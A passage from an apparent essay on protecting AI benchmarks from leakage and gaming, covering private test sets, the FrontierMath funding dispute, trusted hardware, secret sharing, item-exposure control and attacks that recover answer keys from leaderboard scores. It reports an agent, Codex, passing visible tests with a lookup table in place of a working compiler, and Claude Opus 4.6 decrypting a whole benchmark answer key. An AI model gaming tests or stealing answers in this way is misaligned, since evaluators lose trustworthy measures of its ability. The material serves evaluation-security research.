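An owner can also publish every question and withhold the answers. GAIA, a 2023 benchmark for AI assistants, has 466 questions, and its designers withheld the answers to 300 of them for use in a public ranking. Testers can run such a benchmark on their own machines and send in only the results, so nobody has to guard the questions. But anyone can work out the answers and post them, and an agent may then find the post.

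On coding tasks, a tester can divide the tests for a single task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming jobs, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Each job came with a written specification and an average of 59 tests that the agent could run as it worked. Another 93 tests, on average, stayed hidden and combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in a single query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a sound program should pass both sets. The researchers measured

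gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form the machine can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each input in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions used only the visible score, so it selected the table.

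Deliberate tricks like this were rare, although Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One such database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A large gap therefore shows that the visible score is too high, but not that the agent cheated. Hidden tests matter most on long tasks. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with one over 25,000.

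### Four current arrangements

| Benchmark | Public | Private | Who can see the private part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 environments | 55 semi-private, 55 fully private | Providers of tested models see the semi-private set; a few trusted parties see the other |
| FrontierMath | 12 problems | 326 problems | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for a subset |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | A separate set | The organisers |
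| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks | 858 held-out tasks, 276 from companies' private code | The organisers and the partner companies |

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles. The first two versions were mostly public, and the third is mostly private. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists 800 of the first version's 1,000 tasks as public. The second version has two private sets of 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but far more public tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists 25 of the third version's 135 environments as public.

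The middle tier is only "semi-private" because ARC Prize sends those tasks to outside companies' models. It requires every provider to agree not to keep the data, but it accepts that some tasks may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It leaves web search off because a model's search could leak a private task onto the web, and it limits how many models it tests, partly to reduce exposure. When it verifies an outside team's program, staff read the code to check that it doesn't record tasks or contact unknown services, then swap in the private tasks and run it themselves.

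The main score on Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, comes from its published questions. The organisers keep a private set to check whether models have adapted to the public one (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Scale AI, one of the organisers, describes this check as periodic. The private set therefore can't stop an agent from looking up an answer during an ordinary run, but it can help testers interpret the result.

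The held-out tasks in SWE-bench Pro (Deng et al., 2025) come from open-source projects, so their fixes are online even though the tasks are private. Keeping the task list secret makes it harder to train on the tasks, but an agent that recognises the project can still search for the fix. The benchmark's 276 tasks from companies' private code don't have this problem.

Keeping a test set private also doesn't hide the test's format. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, about two weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a different private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with two other models. Even without a leak, practising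 on similar puzzles can make a model's skill look broader than it is.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems were unpublished, so a high score was supposed to be good evidence of ability. The next month, OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model, and it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

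Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see them and their solutions except for a planned holdout set. Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else, and had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know any of this. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

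Epoch argued in its defence that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that AI companies themselves benefit from an uncontaminated test. In the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse.

Even if OpenAI kept its word, the arrangement gave it an advantage over competitors that couldn't see the problems. A developer that can see them can use them to choose between versions of a model, which adapts the model to the test without any training on it.

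Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It also prepared 50 problems for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes what OpenAI had access to when GPT-5.4 came out in 2026. In the main set, OpenAI had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 completely. Withholding whole problems is a better safeguard than withholding only the solutions, because a company with the questions can still pay mathematicians to solve them.

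The scores don't show whether access helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few withheld problems, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage.

Epoch AI set different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page for that collection, anyone can pay for access to the programs that check solutions, and no company can get exclusive access. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark, so the dispute changed disclosure and the holdout sets more than ownership.

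### When the developer runs the model

Even when a test's answers are withheld, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record the questions, because the model has to read them to answer them. The developer could then have experts solve the questions, or the records could accidentally end up in training data.

The usual remedy is a no-retention agreement, in which the provider promises to delete the questions and the model's output once the model has replied. This requires little of the tester, but the tester can't verify the deletion. The agreement can also limit what the tester can measure. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that when ARC Prize verified a puzzle-solving system built on OpenAI's models, the no-retention setting turned off the models' ability to call tools. The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks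 and 76.1% on the public ones. Land also attributes the gap to unfamiliar tasks and an unstable service, so it is unclear how much the loss of tools lowered the score. The effect would probably be larger for an agent that depends on tools.

Some providers don't let testers opt out of data retention. Anthropic required every user of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under that condition. ARC Prize has since listed scores for the model on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Two safety goals conflict here, since a developer can search the records it keeps for misuse, while a tester wants no records kept.

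The tester could instead run the model on its own machines. This is practical for models whose weights, the numbers that make them up, are public. The developer of a closed model would have to hand over its weights, which are its most valuable asset. ARC Prize reserved the fully private part of its first benchmark for systems that could run without outside services, which kept the tasks safe but excluded the leading commercial models.

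Running only the harness on the tester's machines can still expose the problems to whoever hosts the model. For its second round, the First Proof project ran four mathematics systems on fresh cloud machines that it controlled. *First Proof Second Batch* explains that this let the organisers verify the prompts and rule out human help almost completely. But the systems still sent the problems to commercial models over the internet. The organisers could accept this because they planned to publish the problems within days.

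Protected hardware is meant to help when neither side wants to give the other its secrets. Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area of memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read. The processor also produces a signed statement of which program is running, called an attestation. A test could work as follows:

1. The developer and the tester inspect a scoring program and agree on it.
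2. The processor proves that it is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions and answers.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the score.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this for *Attestable Audits* (2025) and ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The prototype shows that the method works, but Llama's weights were already public, so the developer risked little. Agents would be harder to test this way because their tools and working environment would also have to be inside the protected area. Any outside connection could leak the questions.

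Attackers can also break the hardware's protection. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. Running the test in a data centre that neither side controls would be better.

### Splitting a secret among several holders

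To guard against thieves or dishonest staff, an owner can divide the answer key so that no single person has it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this, called secret sharing, in 1979.

Suppose the answer is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each holder gets one point on the line:

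| Holder | 7 + 3x | Share, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |

Any two holders can recover the answer from their shares. Holders 1 and 2, for example, subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the line rises by 3 at each step. Going back one step from holder 1's share of 10 gives the answer, 7.

One holder alone learns nothing about the answer. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but each possible answer from 0 to 10 fits exactly one such line. An answer of 4, for example, fits a line that rises by 6. Because the owner chose the slope at random, all eleven answers remain equally likely. To protect a whole file of answers, the owner would encrypt it and split the encryption key in this way, using much larger numbers.

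An ordinary scorer needs the complete key, so the scoring machine must combine the shares. An agent that controls that machine during scoring can take the whole key. Secret sharing therefore protects a key in storage, but the scorer still needs the isolation described earlier.

For a simple comparison, the holders don't need to reassemble the key. Suppose an agent also answers 7, and its harness splits that answer with the line 7 + 5x, giving shares of 1, 6 and 0. Each holder subtracts the agent's share from its share of the key, which leaves 9, 7 and 5. These lie on a line that starts at 0, so the answers match, and no holder has seen the key. If the answers didn't match, the difference could reveal the key, so the holders would multiply it by a random number that none of them knew before combining their results.

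The same idea can hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester, but then the computers must run the entire model on such shares. TRUCE, a private benchmarking system that Rajore, Chandran and colleagues described in 2024, supports both this kind of cryptography and protected hardware. Its designers found the overhead negligible with protected hardware and "tractable" with cryptography.

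Cryptography removes the need to trust a processor, but it is very slow for language models. In 2023 Dong and colleagues reported that their PUMA system took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a fairly small model. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer would take about 35 days, and a million-token agent run would take more than nine years. Researchers have since found faster methods, but protected hardware is the more realistic option for long agent tests.

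### Checking a test that outsiders can't read

The main objection to private tests is that outsiders can't check the quality of the questions and answers. This is a serious problem because benchmarks contain many errors.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. A separate review, in which five engineers looked at each flagged task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. Some tests demanded details that the instructions didn't mention or even contradicted, and others let incomplete work pass.

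Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

Broken tasks can also reward agents for having seen leaked answers. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the instructions showed one space at the start of a line, while the hidden tests required two. An agent that followed the instructions failed, but one that had read the tests or copied the original fix could pass.

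The best score on SWE-bench Pro suggests that models do pass some of these tasks. By the lower count, 72.6% of the tasks are sound, and another 4.1% are broken mainly because their tests are too lenient. A model that passed all of these would score 76.7%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least about 26 tasks with overly strict tests or faulty instructions. It may have guessed luckily, the tasks may have been unfair but not impossible, or the fixes may have leaked.

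Anyone could have checked the tasks in these two audits, but FrontierMath's errors were harder for outsiders to find because they couldn't read the private problems. In May 2026, 18 months after the benchmark was announced, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June Epoch put the share with errors at 42%. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar, so the earlier scores had been too low. OpenAI had been able to see most of the problems and solutions, so giving a second organisation access isn't enough to catch errors unless it also has the job of checking for them.

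Publishing a few examples doesn't solve the problem either, because outsiders can't tell how representative they are. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private environments as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one.

Trusted auditors could check the private items for faults under a confidentiality agreement, and they wouldn't need to see many. If 30% of the items are broken, a random sample of 20 has less than a 0.1% chance (0.7^20) of containing no broken ones. Even auditors who recognised only half of the broken items would miss them all just 4% of the time. The auditors would have to be independent of the companies whose models take the test, and if they used AI models, they would need the same no-retention terms as the testers. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics, but it reviews the foundation's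 methods and policy, not every result.

Delayed release lets anyone check a test, but only after it has been run. First Proof finished running its second round on June 1, 2026, and reported the results on June 10. It published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs, so readers could look for mistakes in both the questions and the grading. The organisers could not reuse the ten research problems, however, and had to begin preparing a third batch. Organisers of larger benchmarks could avoid replacing every item at once by publishing each group of items as they retire it. Outsiders could then check old scores while the newer items stayed private.

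## Limiting how often items are used and what scores reveal

Even a private item becomes less safe each time it is used, because someone could record it. Scores can also reveal answers to people who have never seen the key. Examination designers have worked on the first problem since the 1980s, and researchers who study machine-learning competitions have worked on the second since about 2015.

### Why adaptive tests overuse their best items

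For a paper exam, the testing body controls how often questions are used through its rules on reusing question sets and retaking the test. A computer-adaptive test that runs all year has no fixed question sets, so the computer has to limit how often each question appears, as Stocking and Lewis (1995) explain in *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing*.

Without such limits, an adaptive test relies on a small part of its pool. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the candidate's ability and picks the question that should improve the estimate most. A common measure of this is

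information = discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information when the candidate has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The amount also depends on the question's discrimination, which is how sharply that chance rises with ability. At 50%, a question with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information, while one with a discrimination of 1 provides only 0.25. An adaptive testing program that picks the most informative question therefore gives its most discriminating questions to nearly everyone of suitable ability. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) calls this greedy choice the most common approach, and an efficient one, but criticises how unevenly it uses the questions. If every candidate starts with the same estimated ability, they all get the same first question.

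### Exposure and overlap

An item's exposure rate is

r = (uses of the item) / (number of tests)

If each test draws k items from a pool of n, the rates at which items are used add up to k, so their mean is k/n. Only a shorter test or a larger pool lowers this mean; spreading use more evenly doesn't change it.

The test overlap rate is the average share of items that two tests have in common. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, showed how to calculate it from the exposure rates, without comparing every pair of tests. An item with rate r appears in both of two randomly chosen tests with a probability of about r². Adding up r² over the pool gives the expected number of shared items, and dividing by k gives their share of the test. The average of r² equals the variance of r plus the square of its mean, so the result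 simplifies to

overlap = (variance of r) / (mean r) + mean r

The formula overestimates overlap when there are few tests. In one of the paper's examples, with four 5-item tests drawn from a pool of 10 items, it gives 65% instead of the true 53%. With 7,000 tests, the error is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

A larger pool may hardly reduce overlap, because of the variance term. Chen and colleagues report results from Chang's 1998 dissertation, which simulated a 30-question test. With no control on how often questions were used, doubling the pool from 360 to 720 questions cut overlap only from 37% to 34%. If every question had been used equally often, overlap would have been 8% and 4%. With either pool, at least one question appeared in every test. In a separate simulation of a 20-question test, the program never used 61% of the pool.

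The formula also works for benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and each run uses 100, so the mean exposure rate is 0.1. If the tester uses all the tasks equally, overlap is 10%. If the tester instead draws every run from the same 500 tasks, using those equally, their exposure rate is 0.2 and the rate for the rest is 0. The variance is then 0.01, and overlap is 0.01/0.1 + 0.1, or 20%. Choe and Chang (2019) derived confidence intervals for overlap on fixed-length tests in *The Asymptotic Distribution of Average Test Overlap Rate in Computerized Adaptive Testing*. These intervals help a tester judge whether such a difference between two designs is real.

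### Capping each item's exposure

The earliest remedy was to choose the first question at random from the five best, the second from the four best, and so on. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, points out that this gives no protection after the fourth question. In Chang's simulations of the smaller pool, this method lowered overlap by less than one percentage point.

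In 1985 Sympson and Hetter proposed a method that became the industry standard. It separates selecting a question from actually giving it to the candidate:

1. The testing body sets a ceiling, such as 20% of tests.
2. It simulates thousands of tests and counts how often the program selects each question.
3. It gives each question a pass probability. For a question selected too often, this is the ceiling divided by the selection rate, so a question selected in 80% of tests gets 0.25. The other questions get 1.
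4. Holding back popular questions makes the program select others more often, so the testing body repeats steps 2 and 3 until the rates settle.
5. In the live test, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 each time it selects a question. If the number is below the pass probability, the candidate gets the question. Otherwise the program drops it for that candidate and tries the next best.

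In Chang's simulations, this cut overlap to about 10% for both pools when the target ceiling on each item's exposure rate was 10%. Overlap can't exceed the highest exposure rate once there are many tests, so the ceiling also limits overlap. But doubling the pool again brought almost no benefit, because the ceiling stayed the same. A tester who enlarges a pool should also lower the ceiling.

The method's simulations are slow, and the testing body has to repeat them whenever the pool changes. Even an item with a low overall rate of use can be used heavily among some candidates. Kelly describes a simulation in which a very hard question went to 20% of all candidates but to nearly 100% of the most able. Later versions of the method therefore limit the rate at each ability level. Testers of AI models would need these limits, because the newest models tend to be near the top of the scale and would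 otherwise all get the same hard items.

In *S2A3*, a paper from Duolingo, Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 sessions of two vocabulary tasks from the company's English test. Their program chooses each question at random, favouring informative questions and giving less weight to overused ones. The researchers aimed to show each question in at most 1% of sessions overall and 10% at any ability level. The highest overall rate was slightly above target, at 1.09% to 1.24%, but no question exceeded 6% at any ability level. Sharpnack and colleagues note that high-stakes tests commonly use a ceiling of about 20%, so theirs is unusually strict.

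Random item ineligibility avoids the advance simulations. van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, proposed holding a lottery before each candidate starts, to decide which questions the program may use. After each test, the program updates every question's chance of being eligible. In the usual case, the rule is

new chance = old chance × ceiling / (exposure rate so far), up to a maximum of 1

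If a question has always been eligible and has appeared in 50% of tests, a ceiling of 25% lowers its chance of being eligible to 0.5. If its exposure rate later falls below the ceiling, that chance rises again. The testing body can remove a leaked question or add a new one while the test is running, and it can set lower ceilings for questions that are easy to memorise.

van der Linden and Veldkamp simulated this on 753 questions from the American law school admission test. Without control, 38 questions or shared reading passages exceeded a 25% ceiling, and these appeared in 70% of tests on average. With the lottery, none exceeded the ceiling by more than one percentage point, and ability estimates were practically as accurate as before. The rates were stable after 1,000 simulated candidates. van der Linden and Choi (2020), in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, later made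 the method respond faster.

A benchmark may never have 1,000 runs, in which case a tester can simply count how often each item has been used and withdraw it when it reaches a quota.

### How long an item lasts

To choose a quota, a tester needs a rough estimate of how quickly items leak. If each use independently has a 0.002 chance of leaking an item, the chance that the item is still secret after u uses is 0.998^u.

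| Uses | Chance that the item is still secret |
|---|---|
| 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 250 | 61% |
| 500 | 37% |

In the 1,000-task benchmark with even use, each task has had 250 uses after 2,500 runs, so about 39% of the tasks in a typical run have leaked. If the tester has used only half of the tasks, each of those has had 500 uses, and the leaked share of a typical run is 63%. Fewer tasks have leaked in total with uneven use, about 316 against 394, but the scores are less trustworthy because every run draws on the heavily used half.

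Retiring each task after 25 uses would keep about 95% of the tasks secret, but the benchmark would last only 250 runs. Testers often repeat each task several times per model, so they could use up those runs quickly and would need a steady supply of new tasks.

The figure of 0.002 is only an illustration, and counting uses makes less sense for models than for people. Each additional human candidate may remember a question, but with a model the main risk comes from whoever can keep the records. If a tester sends one task to the same company's model a hundred times, the company still has only one task to leak. It would be more useful to count how many outside parties have received each item and, separately, how many transcripts contain it.

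### An adaptive test of language models

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) reported exposure and overlap rates for ATLAS, an adaptive test that draws its questions from existing benchmarks. They used the answers of more than 3,000 language models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. ATLAS picks each question after the first at random from the five most informative ones, and usually stops when its estimate of the model's ability is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, it needed an average of 41 questions from a pool of 5,600 at its strictest setting.

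Across the five main benchmarks and three precision settings, overlap was between 11% and 24%, and the reported average exposure was between 4% and 11%. These exposure figures don't fit the usual definition. By that definition, a 41-question test drawn from HellaSwag's 5,600 questions should have a mean exposure of 0.7%, but Li and colleagues report 3.9%. They may have averaged only over the questions that ATLAS used at least once. In that case, ATLAS used about 1,060 questions and left four fifths of the pool unused, much like an exam with no limits on how often items are used. The overlap on HellaSwag was 11%, about 15 times what it would be if all questions were used equally often.

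ATLAS varied its questions between models even less when the pool was small. Li and colleagues also tested it on single subjects from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. At the strictest setting, every model had to answer all 84 computer security questions.

Li and colleagues suggest that low exposure reduces the risk of memorisation and contamination. This would be true of a private pool of questions, but these benchmarks and the ATLAS item banks are public, so a model can learn or look up a question the test has never used.

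Adaptive selection would also be difficult for agent tests, because there are too few agents to estimate each task's difficulty precisely. A tester can still give each run a random sample of tasks, which limits overlap between runs and requires no difficulty estimates. However, some samples will be harder than others, so small differences between agents' scores will mean less.

### How scores reveal answers

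If a leaderboard has 1,000 yes/no questions and reports exactly how many answers are correct, a contestant can recover the whole key without solving any of the questions. The contestant submits any set of answers, then changes one and submits again. The score rises by one if the new answer is right and falls by one if the old one was. After 999 such changes, each to a different question, the contestant can work out the last answer from the total.

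Some scores reveal much more. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes an attack on a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants had to sort 512 medical images into three categories. The score, log loss, depended on the probability a contestant gave to each image's correct category. Whitehill chose the probabilities for up to six images at a time so that each possible combination of correct categories (729 for six images) would produce a different score.

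After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 answers and a perfect score, and ranked fourth out of 848 without training a model for the task. The site's limit of five submissions a day slowed the attack to about 20 days but didn't stop it. Whitehill fell to 225th in the final ranking, however, because new images made up three quarters of that test. Whitehill concludes that organisers should rank contestants only on items that have never contributed to a reported score.

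Adding noise to such scores may not protect the answers. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) shows that for many common scoring formulas, a single submission can reveal every answer even if the organiser adds a limited amount of noise. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) suggests randomly changing some of the reference answers before scoring, or scoring a random subset of the items. Both methods make the recovered answers less certain, but they also make the scores of honest submissions less accurate.

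Most agent benchmarks report only the share of tasks passed, which reveals less. A score on 1,000 tasks has 1,001 possible values, so even the best strategy would need about 100 submissions to recover 1,000 yes/no answers. If the answer is a long random flag, a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about it. Scores therefore leak answers mainly when questions have few possible answers.

### Giving contestants less information

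A limit on submissions slows an attack. At five a day, the one-at-a-time attack on 1,000 questions would take 200 days. But *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) points out that contestants can get around a daily limit by registering extra accounts. A limit works better if it applies to each verified organisation rather than to each account.

Rounding scores to the nearest percentage point usually hides the effect of changing one answer in 1,000. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on yes/no questions that this rounding doesn't stop. The contestant submits many random sets of answers, keeps the sets that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question. With k submissions and n questions, the advantage over guessing grows roughly with √(k/n), although the contestant learns nothing about any other questions. The attack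 still works if the organiser rounds scores to 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions and much coarser than the 0.00001 Kaggle was using.

Blum and Hardt instead propose the Ladder, which reports only clear improvements. The organiser chooses a step, such as one percentage point. If a submission beats the contestant's best published score by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the contestant sees the old score again. Changing one answer in 1,000 moves the score by a tenth of a percentage point, so the one-at-a-time attack reveals nothing unless the contestant can combine many changes into a visible gain. With a one-point step, the published score can rise only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions the contestant makes.

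Blum and Hardt prove that when k submissions are scored on n test examples, the Ladder's worst error grows at most roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n, while an ordinary leaderboard's can grow with √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could therefore make an ordinary leaderboard's error 10 times as large, but would raise the limit on the Ladder's error by only about 26%. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest through a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, the rankings hardly changed.

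The Ladder suits contests better than benchmarks because it doesn't reveal a new model's score if it is worse than the contestant's previous best, while a benchmark normally has to report every model's score. The simplest version also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, a method that doesn't depend on who owns which account.

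The reusable holdout is designed for developers who repeatedly check their work against a private set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes one method, Thresholdout, in which a program compares the score on data the developer already has with the score on the private set. If the two are close, the program returns only the score on the developer's own data, so the developer learns little beyond the fact that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the private score with noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

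To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated pure noise, on which no model can truly exceed 50% accuracy. They used a private set of 10,000 examples to help select a model's inputs and then to score the model. With an ordinary private set, the reported accuracy was more than 63%. With Thresholdout, the model did not overfit to the private set, and the reported accuracy stayed within a few points of 50%.

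The formula in the paper's main proof requires a private set of more than five million items to answer 100 queries to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Agent benchmarks are far smaller. The researchers used looser settings in their experiment and don't intend the proof's values for direct use, but a benchmark with a few hundred tasks still gets no useful guarantee. The method also works best when the public and private items are similar. If the private items are harder, as in ARC-AGI-3, honest developers will exceed the threshold and use up the budget.

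### When an agent takes the whole key

Exposure control is designed for items that leak one at a time, as they do when candidates memorise questions. Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted all 1,266 BrowseComp answers at once, including those to questions it had never been asked. Using each item rarely gives no protection against an agent that can do this.

A small chance of such a theft can outweigh the gain from limiting use. In the 1,000-task benchmark, a task has been used 500 times after 5,000 runs and has a 37% chance of still being secret. Halving its uses would raise that to 61%. But if each run also has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing the whole key, the chance that none of the 5,000 runs has exposed it is only 8%. The task's overall chance of still being secret is then 3%, or 5% with half the uses. Isolating the key would help far more than halving the uses.

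Exposure control becomes useful again if the tester stores the answer key in parts. If the machines for each run hold only the answers to that run's 100 tasks, an agent that breaks into them gets a tenth of the key. The overlap rate then measures how much the stolen answers would help in another run. They would cover about 10 of its tasks if all tasks are used equally often, and about 20 in the uneven design.

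This protection weakens if agents can share what they find. If each run draws its 100 tasks at random, 22 runs together cover about 90% of the pool. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so a group of 22 is plausible. The tester would also have to keep the runs from communicating, or give all simultaneous runs the same tasks and then retire those tasks together.

Restricting the information in scores doesn't help against a stolen key, because the agent can submit the right answers the first time without learning from its scores. The Ladder would publish the result as a genuine improvement, and Thresholdout would return a high private score with a little noise. To show that the agent lacks the skill being tested, the tester would need items whose answers the agent had not stolen, like the new images on which Whitehill fell to 225th place.

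## Fresh items and tasks without a stored answer

A stolen answer key is worthless if the next run uses different items, or if nobody had an answer to store in the first place. Testers can arrange this in four ways:

| Where the items come from | What stays secret | For how long | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent facts, contests or bug reports | Often nothing; the items are just too new for the model's training data | Until newer models train on them | Agents look up the answers, or the supply of new items dries up |
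| A template filled in at test time | The random settings | Until the agent has answered | Agents reproduce the settings or learn the template |
| Events that haven't happened yet | Nothing, because nobody knows the outcome | Until the event | Results arrive too late |
| Unsolved problems with checkable solutions | Nothing, because nobody has a solution | Until someone publishes one | The checker accepts wrong work or rejects correct work |

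### Recent contests and code

LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from three contest websites and records the date of each contest, so a tester can use only problems from after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Several models did abruptly worse on LeetCode problems that appeared after the models' training cutoff or release, according to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* (2026). This suggests that training on the older problems had raised their scores.

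*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) looked for a similar drop in DeepSeek-V3, whose cutoff was July 2024. The clearest drops came in April and May instead, so the paper does not claim to have detected a leak at the cutoff.

In July 2026, the newest of LiveCodeBench's 1,055 public problems dated from April 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Anthropic's current models, so none of the problems are new to them. A tester could collect problems published after that cutoff, but only a few months' worth would exist. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, state no cutoff. Some models have more than one cutoff. The data for Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training ends in September 2025, but the data for its later training runs to May 2026.

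White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, describe a broader benchmark of about 1,000 questions. They planned to replace a sixth of the questions in each monthly update and publish the new ones a month later, so that some would always be private. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that such questions don't stay fresh for long after publication, because developers' training data soon includes them.

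The tester still has to block network access, because people post solutions to contest problems online. White and colleagues built one of their coding tasks from a public collection of these solutions.

Columbia DAPLab's *Live Kernel Crash Resolution* (2026) gives agents newly reported Linux kernel crashes to repair. As long as the kernel's developers haven't published a fix, an agent has none to look up.

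### LiveBrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how much of an agent's score on web-research benchmarks comes from searching. Without tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four tries. This doesn't prove the answers had leaked, since a model with broad knowledge can guess some of them.

The researchers then built a benchmark of 335 questions, each depending on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They took recent events from six databases covering news, films, video games, security flaws, sports and earthquakes. They discarded famous events, which models might learn about quickly, and facts that might still change. Trained annotators turned the rest into questions that require several steps of research. Reviewers removed any question that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes, and any that could be answered from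 older web pages alone.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. These are some of the results:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
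| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

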